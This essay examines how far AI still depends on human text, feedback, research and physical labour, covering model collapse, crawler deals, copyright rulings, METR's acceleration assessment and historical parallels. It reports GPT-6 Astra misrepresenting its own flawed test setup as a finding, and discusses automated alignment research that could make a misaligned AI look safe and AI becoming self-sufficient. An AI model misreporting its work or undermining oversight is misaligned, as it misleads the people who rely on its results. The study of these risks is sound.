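Small models can now learn from synthetic text alone. *It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a collection of almost 80 billion tokens that AI models generated, mostly from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. Qwen3-0.6B, a model of similar size, was trained on far more text, but models trained only on SYNTH came within 5 percentage points of it on multiple-choice tests and within 1 point on open-ended ones. A SYNTH model also beat two otherwise identical models, one trained on Wikipedia itself and the other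 on educational PDFs, by 11 to 17 points.

SYNTH contains roughly a thousand tokens for each token of the articles it was based on, but it depended on more human writing than this ratio suggests. The models that generated it had learned from human text. Wikipedia's volunteers wrote the articles and had already picked out most of them as especially important. Models trained on SYNTH also did worse on tests that reward broad knowledge of the web.

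After pretraining, developers teach the model how to respond. In the standard method, people write sample answers and choose the better of two replies, and the developer trains the model to produce replies like those they preferred. Other models can also write and compare answers. OpenAI used specialised models to generate examples of instruction-following, reasoning and coding. But Anthropic still hires crowd workers to compare answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1.

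People are easiest to replace where a computer can check the answer. A program can change the numbers in a maths problem, work out the new solution and reward the model for getting it right. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (2026) lists several collections of automatically generated puzzles for this kind of training, and a 2025 paper that used a single training example.

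No program can reliably judge a legal memo or a business plan, so developers turn to experts. OpenAI worked with experienced professionals to create data that represents real office work. Experts can also write a rubric, a list of criteria that a model then uses to grade answers, as in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026). If grading an answer by hand takes five minutes and writing a rubric takes an hour, using one rubric for 10,000 answers would replace about 833 hours of expert grading with one hour of writing. Good experts might charge more for that hour, but developers would need far fewer hours, and researchers are already working on having models write the rubrics.

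Everyday use of AI also supplies training data. OpenAI may train on conversations with ChatGPT unless users opt out, while Anthropic trains on chats that users allow it to use and on data from its employees' use of unreleased models. Simulated users are a partial substitute. SYNTH, for example, uses a model trained to write questions of varying difficulty from imaginary people with different backgrounds and styles. But simulated users are unlikely to reveal a need that nobody building the simulation had thought of.

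### Training models on model output

In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues published an experiment suggesting that models can't learn indefinitely from one another, which would mean developers still need to collect some human text. They trained models on the output of earlier models. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises the result, which researchers call model collapse, as the disappearance of rare events and a severe narrowing of the models' behaviour.

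Chance explains part of this loss. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 in the original text mentions a rare disease, and a model that has learned this rate generates 1,000 sentences to train its successor. There is a 37 percent chance that none of them mentions the disease, in which case neither the successor nor any later model can learn about it. Fresh human text can restore what a model has lost, much as exchanging DNA could repair the decaying genomes of insect symbionts.

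*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is inevitable in a simplified case, where the data follow a bell curve and each generation learns only from the output of the one before. After T generations, the expected distance from the original data is at least

1 − exp(−T²d / 128πn)

A distance of 0 means the data are the same as the original, and 1 means the two no longer overlap. d is roughly the number of independent ways in which the data vary, and n is the size of the smallest sample that any generation learns from. If d is 100 and n is 10,000, the distance is at least 0.002 after 10 generations, 0.22 after 100 and 0.63 after 200. Larger samples delay the collapse but don't prevent it. The result is different if even 1 percent of the data are real.

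Developers rarely throw away all their human text. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is less severe when each generation of models adds synthetic data to the real data instead of replacing it. But *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) finds that accumulating data in this way can't make models better from one generation to the next.

*Context Collapse* cites a more pessimistic theoretical result, a proof that adding training data can stop improving a model if as little as 0.1 percent of the data is synthetic. This is compatible with the finding about 1 percent real data, which is about whether errors build up over generations. This stall in improvement may be avoidable, since *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) finds that, in a simple statistical model, it occurs when real and synthetic data are mixed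 but not when training happens in two stages.

Tests on realistic language models have been more encouraging. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found no sign of degradation when models learned from a mixture of natural and rephrased text, though textbook-style synthetic text produced patterns resembling collapse. These models were trained on synthetic data for only one round, so the tests can't rule out slow damage over many rounds. But OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra partly on output from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and it is more capable than any of them.

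Model collapse is a good reason not to train models carelessly on AI-generated text, but it hasn't stopped progress. Checking helps a great deal, because developers who can discard wrong answers pass fewer errors on to the next model. Text from the web is harder to filter. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that the known remedies assume that a developer controls the whole process, knows which model generated the text or has reliable labels. None of these conditions normally holds for text collected by a crawler, a program that copies web pages.

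These results suggest that developers need human text, but not necessarily that they need people to keep writing. They already have text from before chatbots existed and can reuse it. New writing matters most for things that old text can't contain, such as this week's news or the quirks of a new programming tool.

### Visitors, blocks and licences

Websites used to let search engines copy their pages in return for visitors. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects pages for more than a fifth of the web, measures how well AI companies reciprocate by dividing the number of pages a company's crawlers fetch by the number of visitors its services send back. SEOmator's *GEO Data Report, October 2026* gives the figures by month.

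| Company | January 2026 | May 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 47,778 | 12,873 | 1,913 | 484 |
| OpenAI | 1,308 | 1,065 | 255 | 782 |
| Perplexity | 111 | 138 | 295 | 4,049 |
| Google | 3.7 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

Anthropic's crawl-to-click ratio was as high as 286,000 in January 2025, according to Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap*. It fell mostly because Claude began sending people to the sites it cited. The October figure for OpenAI is too high because many of ChatGPT's links stopped including the information that shows websites where visitors came from. Anthropic told Dataconomy (2025) that it couldn't confirm Cloudflare's numbers. The ratio also depends on the purpose of the crawling, since a crawler that only gathers training data can't send visitors back to the sites it crawls (PPC Land).

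Website owners can refuse to supply their content for AI training. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has blocked AI training crawlers by default on new sites. Owners can also use a robots.txt file to request that crawlers avoid some or all of their pages. SEOmator reports that of 4,367 such files on leading sites in October 2026, 639 disallowed OpenAI's training crawler, but only 292 disallowed its search crawler. Many owners evidently don't want to supply training data but do want to appear in AI answers.

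Websites have less choice with Google. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, complain that Google uses one crawler for both search and AI, so it's hard for a website to refuse AI use without also leaving search. Google supplies about 88 percent of the visitors that websites get from referrals, so a website that left would lose most of those visitors. All three work for Cloudflare, which sells tools for controlling crawlers, so they have an interest in describing the problem as serious and the tools as effective.

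Websites have found it harder to charge AI crawlers than to block them. In 2025, Cloudflare launched Pay Per Crawl, which let sites charge for each page a crawler fetched. It has since moved to Pay Per Use, which, according to Cloudflare's *Making AI search smarter*, links payment to whether an AI answer cites the page. A page fetched once for training could contribute to billions of answers that never cite it.

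Licensing deals have gone mainly to large publishers. Weiss and colleagues count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023, but think the deals are unlikely to make up for the advertising and other revenue publishers have lost. OpenAI states that it doesn't pursue partnerships only to get publicly available data. It wants, among other things, permission to show articles to its users and access to archives its crawler can't reach.

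### What the courts have decided

A publisher has a much better alternative to making a deal if it can win in court. The main question in the United States is whether training AI counts as fair use, which allows some copying without permission. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reported in November that the courts hadn't settled this question.

The best-known payment is the $1.5 billion book settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which a court approved in July 2026 (Mills, 2026, *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*). It is a poor guide to what training data is worth. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* explains that the judge had considered Anthropic's use of books for training separately from its storage of pirated copies. A company can avoid the piracy problem by buying its books.

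Publishers had a clearer win in September 2026 against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that wanted law firms to use its legal search engine instead of Westlaw. Ross's contractors had used thousands of Westlaw headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law, to write about 25,000 training memos. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), Judge Montgomery-Reeves held for the appeals court that using the headnotes this way was not fair use.

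Ross's system only returned passages from existing court opinions, so the ruling may not extend to models that write new text. Madigan (2026), writing for a group that represents copyright holders in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, thinks the court's reasoning threatens those models too. Authors Alliance, in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), calls the ruling a disservice to fair use. In a larger case in New York, publishers are suing OpenAI over 10.8 million works. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reports that OpenAI has cited arguments from the US government, among others.

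### Who gained bargaining power

If those 10.8 million works average 1,000 tokens each, they would make up about 0.1 percent of a 10-trillion-token training set. OpenAI could probably leave them out without much effect on its models' general ability. A court order to pay for them, or to stop using models trained on them, would give the publishers far more bargaining power than withholding their next million articles would.

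Large publishers have lawyers, recognised brands and paywalled archives. Experts have skills that crawlers can't copy, at least until models trained on their answers and rubrics can do the same work. Most people who contributed to AI have none of these advantages. Someone who spent ten years answering programming questions on Stack Overflow supplied useful training data, but OpenAI made its 2024 deal for that data with the company that owns the site. A crowd worker who asks for higher pay competes with other workers and with models that rate answers.

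Contributors also can't take back what they have already given. During training, each passage slightly changes many of the same numbers as every other passage, so engineers have no separate copy to delete. Researchers are developing methods to remove the influence of particular material from a trained model, but the sure way is to train a new model without it. A request in robots.txt can keep a page out of later crawls, and OpenAI also tries to apply such requests to public datasets that other people collected. But an earlier model may have been trained on the page and then used to generate synthetic text for training its successor, which would pass on some of the page's influence.

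A strike by writers would be weaker than a strike by factory workers, which stops production. If everyone stopped writing tomorrow, existing models would keep working and developers would keep the text they had. The pressure on developers would build gradually as the models fell out of date. That could matter more as people use AI to look things up, because publishers can withhold current information that older text can't replace. SEOmator reports that fetching pages for search and answers rose from 2.6 percent of AI crawler requests in January 2026 to 11.6 percent in October.

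### Whether AI shrinks its own supply

AI might weaken the communities whose writing it learned from, much as fertiliser left clover with worse bacteria to fall back on. The best evidence comes from Stack Overflow, where Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that activity fell by about a quarter within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, relative to similar platforms and to places where access to ChatGPT was restricted. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) reports that the decline has continued.

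Easy questions on Stack Overflow declined fastest. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, studied more than two million questions from 2020 to 2025 and used AI to sort a sample of 54,600 by difficulty. The share of basic questions fell from about 33 percent before ChatGPT to 6.7 percent three years later, while the share of advanced questions rose from 15 to 53.8 percent. If the total number of questions had fallen by only a quarter, people would have asked about 5 basic questions for every 33 they asked before. The drop in easy questions was concentrated in topics on which the site already had plenty of material. There was no similar shift between common and rare topics in an earlier period, from 2019 to 2022.

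This pattern is less worrying for AI companies than the total suggests. The questions people stopped asking were mostly ones models could already answer. Those that remain are harder and more often about unfamiliar subjects, where models have the most to learn. But someone still has to answer them. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026) found that people who had mainly answered questions wrote far fewer answers after ChatGPT's release, even though they asked about as many questions as before. Beginners who would once have learned by asking and answering easy questions may also never become the experts who answer hard ones, though none of these studies followed people for long enough to find out.

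The decline may partly reflect discussion moving to places that researchers can't see. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* argues that the same reasoning could now be happening in private chats and company wikis. A programmer who describes a bug to ChatGPT, tries its suggestion and reports that it failed has produced much the same information as a Stack Overflow thread. OpenAI may be able to train on that conversation, but other programmers and rival AI companies can't read it. AI companies with many users could keep receiving human data while the public loses access to it, and the people who provide that data would have no publisher to negotiate for them.

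## The people who research, build and maintain AI

AI depends on researchers and engineers to turn text and feedback into better models, and on other people to make the chips, build the data centres and repair the power lines needed to run them. If AI could do all this work, the AI side would be much better able to manage without people. AI has gone furthest towards taking over the research.

### AI's share of the research

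Engineers at Anthropic increasingly direct and review code instead of writing it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer there added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, largely because Claude wrote it. The company warns that counting lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Faster coding also speeds up only part of the job. Suppose an engineer spends half her time coding and half deciding what to try and interpreting the results. If coding becomes eight times as fast, she completes only about 1.8 times as many projects, because the other half of her work takes as long as before. Even instant coding would only double her output. Thomas Kwa of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, makes this kind of argument about Anthropic's figure, though some of his colleagues disagree with his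 assumptions.

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out whether AI was speeding up progress as well as coding. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

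Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the assessment and explains where the uncertainty comes from. The estimate METR could publish uses an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. On that index, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4.

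METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If progress has risen from 1 unit a year to 2, for example, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra unit, or 40 percent of all progress. METR also found that AI couldn't yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it soon might.

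AI may still be making the research itself much more than twice as fast. Linch (2026) points out in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that progress also depends on chips and data, which faster research doesn't directly supply, and that researchers find the easiest ideas first. Doubling overall progress would therefore require far more than twice as much research.

Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Readers therefore know that METR saw no clear obstacle to further acceleration, but not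 which human contributions are still scarce. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's unreleased models.

An earlier disclosure shows why independent access matters. Anthropic's public risk report in August gave the speed-up from AI as less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version said the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

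Models that anyone can use are improving quickly too. In March 2025, the best succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached task lengths of up to 27 hours by November 2026, on harder tasks with checkable answers.

### Agents that do safety research

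AI agents can already run some research projects from the first idea to the final test. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents retrain AI models to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deceiving users, flattering them, and complying with prompts designed to bypass the models' restrictions. The agents proposed training methods and data, tested them, and used the results to improve their next attempt.

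The agents found fixes for all ten problems without making the models less capable. Anthropic reports that the best fixes also worked on tests the agents hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20 percent.

The agents' advantage came partly from repeated testing, so their first ideas weren't necessarily better than the humans'. But AI can substitute for researchers partly because it can test many ideas cheaply. In an earlier project, nine agents did 800 hours of research for about $18,000, or $22 an hour. According to Anthropic, the method they found performed almost as well as training a model on correct answers.

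Chen and colleagues deliberately chose failures that public benchmarks could measure, but much safety research can't be measured that way. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automating such research could convince researchers that a dangerously misaligned AI is safe, even if the AI agents doing the work aren't trying to sabotage it. If that's right, AI companies need people who can spot a misleading result. That need gives those people bargaining power only if the companies recognise it, and a company that trusts a misleading result won't realise it needs them.

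### Judgement that models still lack

In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether models could do its employees' jobs. It gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average.

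In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) count that as failure because someone still has to find and fix the mistakes, some of which are serious. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do, which would have misled a manager who trusted the write-up.

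Newer models did better in November, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans.

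The result is less reassuring for human researchers than it looks. Epoch had removed a chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. If a test drops tasks once models can usually do them, models will keep failing it even as people do less of the work.

*TASTE* isolates one part of a researcher's judgement, the ability to tell which project is worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude write proposals for AI safety projects and asked experienced researchers to score them. The researchers worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one scored clearly higher and the researchers were confident.

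Claude Fable 5 chose the higher-scoring proposal in 60 percent of the 92 pairs, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing and an estimated 77 percent for human researchers. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, so ability at other tasks doesn't guarantee good judgement of research.

The human advantage is real but modest. The benchmark covers the pairs of proposals on which people were most likely to agree. Before discussion, and with less confident scores included, the researchers agreed only 53 percent of the time. Each model's score could also be off by about ten percentage points because the benchmark has so few pairs. When the two proposals addressed different questions, Fable 5 was right 69 percent of the time. Baig and colleagues think future models could catch up with people.

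Judgement also matters less when experiments are cheap, because a lab that can afford to try two competing proposals doesn't need to know in advance which is better. As long as computing power is scarce, good judgement saves a lot of money, but a few dozen people might supply all the judgement a company needs. The planthopper bacterium *Vidania* has survived though it can make only one amino acid, and human researchers could similarly keep a place in AI development after losing most of their role.

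### When AI might replace the best researchers

Several forecasters brought their dates forward after METR's assessment, as Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *Quickly, There's No Time*. They include the AI Futures Project, which published its new dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). Lermen (2026) reports predictions by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data on how much of its research is done by AI.

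| Forecaster | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Probably 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Todd | Near-full automation of Anthropic's research | Plausibly the end of 2027 |
| Pachocki | A fully automated research system | 2028 |
| Clark | AI research with no human involvement | 60 percent chance by the end of 2028 |

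Pachocki and Clark know things that outsiders don't, but their companies also benefit if investors believe them. Pachocki had predicted an automated research intern by late 2026. He considers GPT-6 Astra to be one, according to Latent Space, which tested the model before its release. Independent forecasters have sometimes been too cautious. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz.

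The forecasts with the shortest timelines assume that as AI speeds up AI research, the resulting systems speed it up further. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra calculates that a simple extrapolation based on this assumption leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence. The extrapolation could fail if good ideas become harder to find or experiments have to wait for chips.

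*What will be left for us to work on?*, from the publication AI as Normal Technology, takes seriously the possibility that AI will improve itself, but disagrees that any milestone in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. Some of the early dates in the table could still be right, because a company could automate all its research in 2028 and still depend for years on electricians, chip makers and paying customers.

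### Chips, power and repair

The physical work is harder to hand over because each part depends on others. AI needs chips, which are made in factories full of specialised machines. The Dutch company ASML has long been the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Data centres also need buildings, cooling, power stations and cables, and people have to mine and refine the materials for all of these.

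An AI system might keep running for a while without people, but its hardware would wear out. If a tenth of its chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, fewer than half would be left after seven years. Robots could do the repairs, but they wear out too, so they would also have to build more robots.

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines self-sufficiency as the point at which a population of AI systems could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. In January 2026, Cotra thought this plausible within 5 to 10 years. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she called it more likely than not within 10 years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee told Asterisk that this was "pretty unlikely", but found it hard to give a number.

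Part of the disagreement is about how fast AI could improve physical technology. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) asks readers to imagine that by 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as robotics, batteries and materials. Cotra then asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would make each calendar year.

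Suppose that in 2028, robots able to run the whole chip industry are still 30 years away at the old pace of progress. If AI then delivers ten years of progress a year, the robots arrive in 2031. If it delivers only two, because building factories and testing materials take time, they arrive in 2043. So two people could agree about when AI will automate research and still disagree by 12 years about when it could do without human physical labor.

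A single missing skill could also keep AI dependent on people, much as one missing step in making DNA's building blocks keeps the symbiont in *Paulinella* dependent on its host. An AI economy that could do everything except repair one kind of machine would still need people to repair it, at least until the AI found a workaround.

Self-sufficient AI wouldn't make humans useless straight away. Cotra describes a later stage at which people would be worse than useless for any physical goal, from mining ore to launching a rocket, and every country would rely on a fully automated military. Between these two stages, AI could manage without people but might still do better with them, so cooperation could still produce some surplus to share.

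### Needing some people without needing most

Most people could lose their bargaining power well before AI became self-sufficient. If AI companies and their suppliers needed only 100,000 people in a world of eight billion, AI would still depend on humans, but only one person in 80,000 would have any work to withhold from those companies.

Cotra suggests tracking how many people a given population of AI systems would need, and whether those people would have to be experts. An AI that knows how to repair a cooling system could talk almost anyone through the job. It would still need a person to do the physical work, but if one worker refused, it could use any of millions of others. A large workforce of easily replaced workers could therefore have less bargaining power than a small group of experts whose knowledge no AI had acquired.

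AI researchers have already used this kind of power. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days. The board had the legal authority to dismiss him, but it couldn't run the company without its staff. The same threat would be weaker if AI could do most of the staff's work.

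The employees used their power to bring back their boss, and many of them owned shares in the company. A small group of specialists is easier to organise than the public, but also easier for an AI company to win over with pay and shares. Its members may get a better deal by joining the AI side than by holding out for everyone else. Some might refuse to build a system they thought dangerous, but that would help the public only if colleagues or AI agents couldn't build it without them.

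People can keep control of a scarce machine after their skills are no longer scarce. If robots replaced every worker at ASML, the company could still decline to sell its machines, and the Dutch government could still block their export. Dutch voters would have some influence over AI without doing any of the work, as long as they controlled their government and no rival made equally good machines.

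## Workers, taxpayers and soldiers

AI developers may eventually need very few people, but most governments and employers still need many to work, pay taxes and fight. Duvenaud told Wiblin that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries "because they've needed us". In his account, democracy spread because countries that educated their people and gave them a say had better armies and more productive economies. Those countries would lose that advantage if AI did the work and the fighting.

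People can influence a ruler by offering something the ruler wants, such as labour or taxes, or by threatening to cause trouble. A machine that replaces a farm worker reduces what he can offer, but it may also give him a reason to riot.

### Votes and the threat of revolt

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that European elites gave more people the vote because they feared revolution. An elite facing unrest can promise poor relief or lower rents, but it can break the promise once the unrest ends. A vote is harder to take back, and the new voters can use it to protect what they have gained. Acemoglu and Robinson treat the vote as a solution to the kind of problem in the bargaining example, where humans had no way to hold the AI side to a deal after its position improved.

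Some of the best evidence comes from Britain's Reform Act of 1832. In 1830 and 1831, farm workers burned haystacks and smashed threshing machines in the Swing riots. *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) counts the riots within 10 kilometres of each English constituency. Constituencies with more riots nearby tended to elect more supporters of reform in 1831. Only a small minority of men could vote, so the result shows how the riots affected people who already had power.

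The threshing machines had taken away much of the labourers' winter work, and Caprettini and Voth (2020) found in *Rage against the Machines* that places with more machines had more riots. So these workers influenced an election just as employers were starting to need them less. But they gained little themselves. The authorities hanged 19 rioters and transported about 500 to Australia, and most farm labourers did not get the vote until 1884.

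The pattern also appears outside Britain. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, studied European countries between 1820 and 1938 and found that they were more likely to extend the vote after revolutionary events in neighbouring countries. Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, offer a different explanation that doesn't require anyone to threaten the elite. They argue that many members of the elite wanted politicians to stop buying support with favours and spend more on things like clean water, and that a larger electorate gave politicians a reason to do so.

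### Armies and political rights

Britain extended the vote again in 1918, after millions of men had fought in the First World War. The electorate grew from under 8 million to over 21 million. Men could normally vote from the age of 21, but those who had served could vote from 19, and Parliament barred many conscientious objectors from voting for five years. In 1971, during the Vietnam War, the United States lowered its voting age to 18, partly because it was already drafting men of that age.

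Mass armies also seem to have led to higher taxes on the rich. Scheve and Stasavage (2010), in *The Conscription of Wealth*, found that countries that mobilised large armies for the First World War raised these taxes much more than countries that didn't. Politicians could argue that the rich should pay more because the poor were sending their sons to fight.

Military service often brought people little political power, though. Prussia introduced general conscription in 1814, but from 1849 to 1918 it weighted votes by taxes paid, so the richest few percent of voters had as much say as the poorest 80 percent or so. Black Americans fought in both world wars and came home to southern states that kept most of them from voting. A state can evidently need people's service without giving them power, particularly if it can punish those who refuse.

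*Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2014) studied 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000 and found that railways made huge armies possible in the nineteenth century, while precise long-range weapons made them less desirable in the late twentieth. The United States stopped drafting soldiers in 1973, and young Americans kept the vote they had gained two years earlier. This counts against the idea that rights disappear as soon as the need that led to them does. But the country still needed those young people as workers and taxpayers, so this is only a partial test.

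### States that live on oil

A government that can sell oil has less need to tax its people. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic, even after accounting for income. He suggested that low taxes make people less inclined to demand a say, and that oil money pays for patronage and police. Oil can also make a country rich without moving its people into education and skilled work.

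In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner describe a large literature that also links oil to weak bureaucracies, civil conflict and slow growth. Tsui's *More Oil, Less Democracy* (2011) used the timing and size of oil discoveries to better isolate oil's effect on democracy. Finding 100 billion barrels, about as much as Iraq originally had, left a country's democracy score almost 20 percentage points below its previous trend after 30 years.

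Haber and Menaldo (2011) dispute the link in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* They followed individual countries over time, some from 1800, because countries with oil may differ from those without it in ways unrelated to oil. Countries did not become less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals, and if anything became more democratic.

Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that foreign companies kept most of the profits until governments nationalised their oil industries in the 1970s. They found that oil did make countries less likely to become democratic after that. Smith and Waldner are still sceptical, and attribute the apparent worldwide effect to particular historical events in the Middle East and North Africa.

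Andersen and Ross's reply matters for AI because private companies own most of the AI industry. If oil harms democracy mainly when the revenue goes straight to the government, the closest parallel would be a state that owned its AI industry or drew most of its revenue from a few AI companies.

### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect AI to affect governments much as oil has. They think AI that replaces labour will require a lot of capital, belong to a few companies and states, and bring in money without most people's help. Governments and companies would then have less reason to pay wages or fund schools and health care. Parents might still want human teachers, for example, but a state that got nothing from educating their children would have less reason to pay those teachers.

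The resource curse could be stronger with AI than with oil. Saudi Arabia has a reason to train its people for other work because demand for oil may fall. A state that relied on AI would have less reason to do so, because AI would keep improving. Oil states also need people to run ministries and armies, but AI might be able to run both.

An early sign would be a change in where taxes come from. Drago and Laine report that corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of the average revenue of OECD countries, a group of mostly rich democracies, in 2022. Norway gets about 30 percent of its state revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia gets about 75 percent. If taxes on AI companies supplied as large a share as oil does in these two countries while income tax shrank, governments would depend much less on people having jobs.

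But oil money hasn't affected every country the same way. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had had the same autocratic ruler since the 1970s. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine draw on research by Eibl and Hertog, who argue that rulers who face a credible threat of revolt spend more on welfare, as Oman's did. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people from a government with AI surveillance and cheap armed drones.

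Norway has done far better than either. Its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen, and it has stayed a democracy. It had honest courts, a capable civil service and free elections before it found oil. Masi and Ricciuti (2019) found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies avoided the harm. This suggests that AI revenue would be more dangerous in a dictatorship or a weak democracy than in Norway.

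AI may also be a less reliable source of easy money than oil. An oilfield keeps much of its value even if its owner does nothing, but an AI company has to keep spending to stay ahead of rivals. If several companies sell equally good AI, competition could push prices down towards the cost of running it, and customers would receive most of the benefit. The easy money might then go to whoever owned the scarce chips, land or power stations.

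### Aristocrats and kings

The English aristocrats in Duvenaud's example kept their land but mostly missed out on the new industrial wealth. As he understands it, they ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms.

Landowners did well for most of that period. Rubinstein (1981) found in *Men of Property* that they made up more than half of Britain's richest people until about 1880. Some had coal under their estates, and others owned fields that became part of London. From the 1870s, cheap American grain pushed down farm rents, and higher inheritance taxes later led many families to sell land. The House of Lords lost its power to veto most laws in 1911.

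The aristocrats' relative decline is easier to document. Farmland made up more than half of Britain's wealth in 1700 and only a tiny part by 2010, according to Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013). A family could keep every acre and still own a much smaller share of the country's wealth. The same could happen to someone whose only assets were a house and some savings if most new wealth came from AI companies. An investor with shares across the whole economy would be better protected.

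British kings lost control of the money from their own lands and from customs duties. In 1760, George III gave up the income from the Crown's lands in return for a fixed annual payment. The Crown still formally owns those lands, but the Treasury receives the profits. No monarch has refused to approve an act of Parliament since 1708. The royal family still lives very comfortably, so its history illustrates a loss of influence better than a loss of livelihood. It lost that influence to other people, who could later gain a share of it by winning the vote.

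### What an hour of human work would be worth

Economists' standard answer to the fear that AI will leave people with nothing useful to do is comparative advantage. Even if AI is better at everything, people can specialise in whatever they are least bad at.

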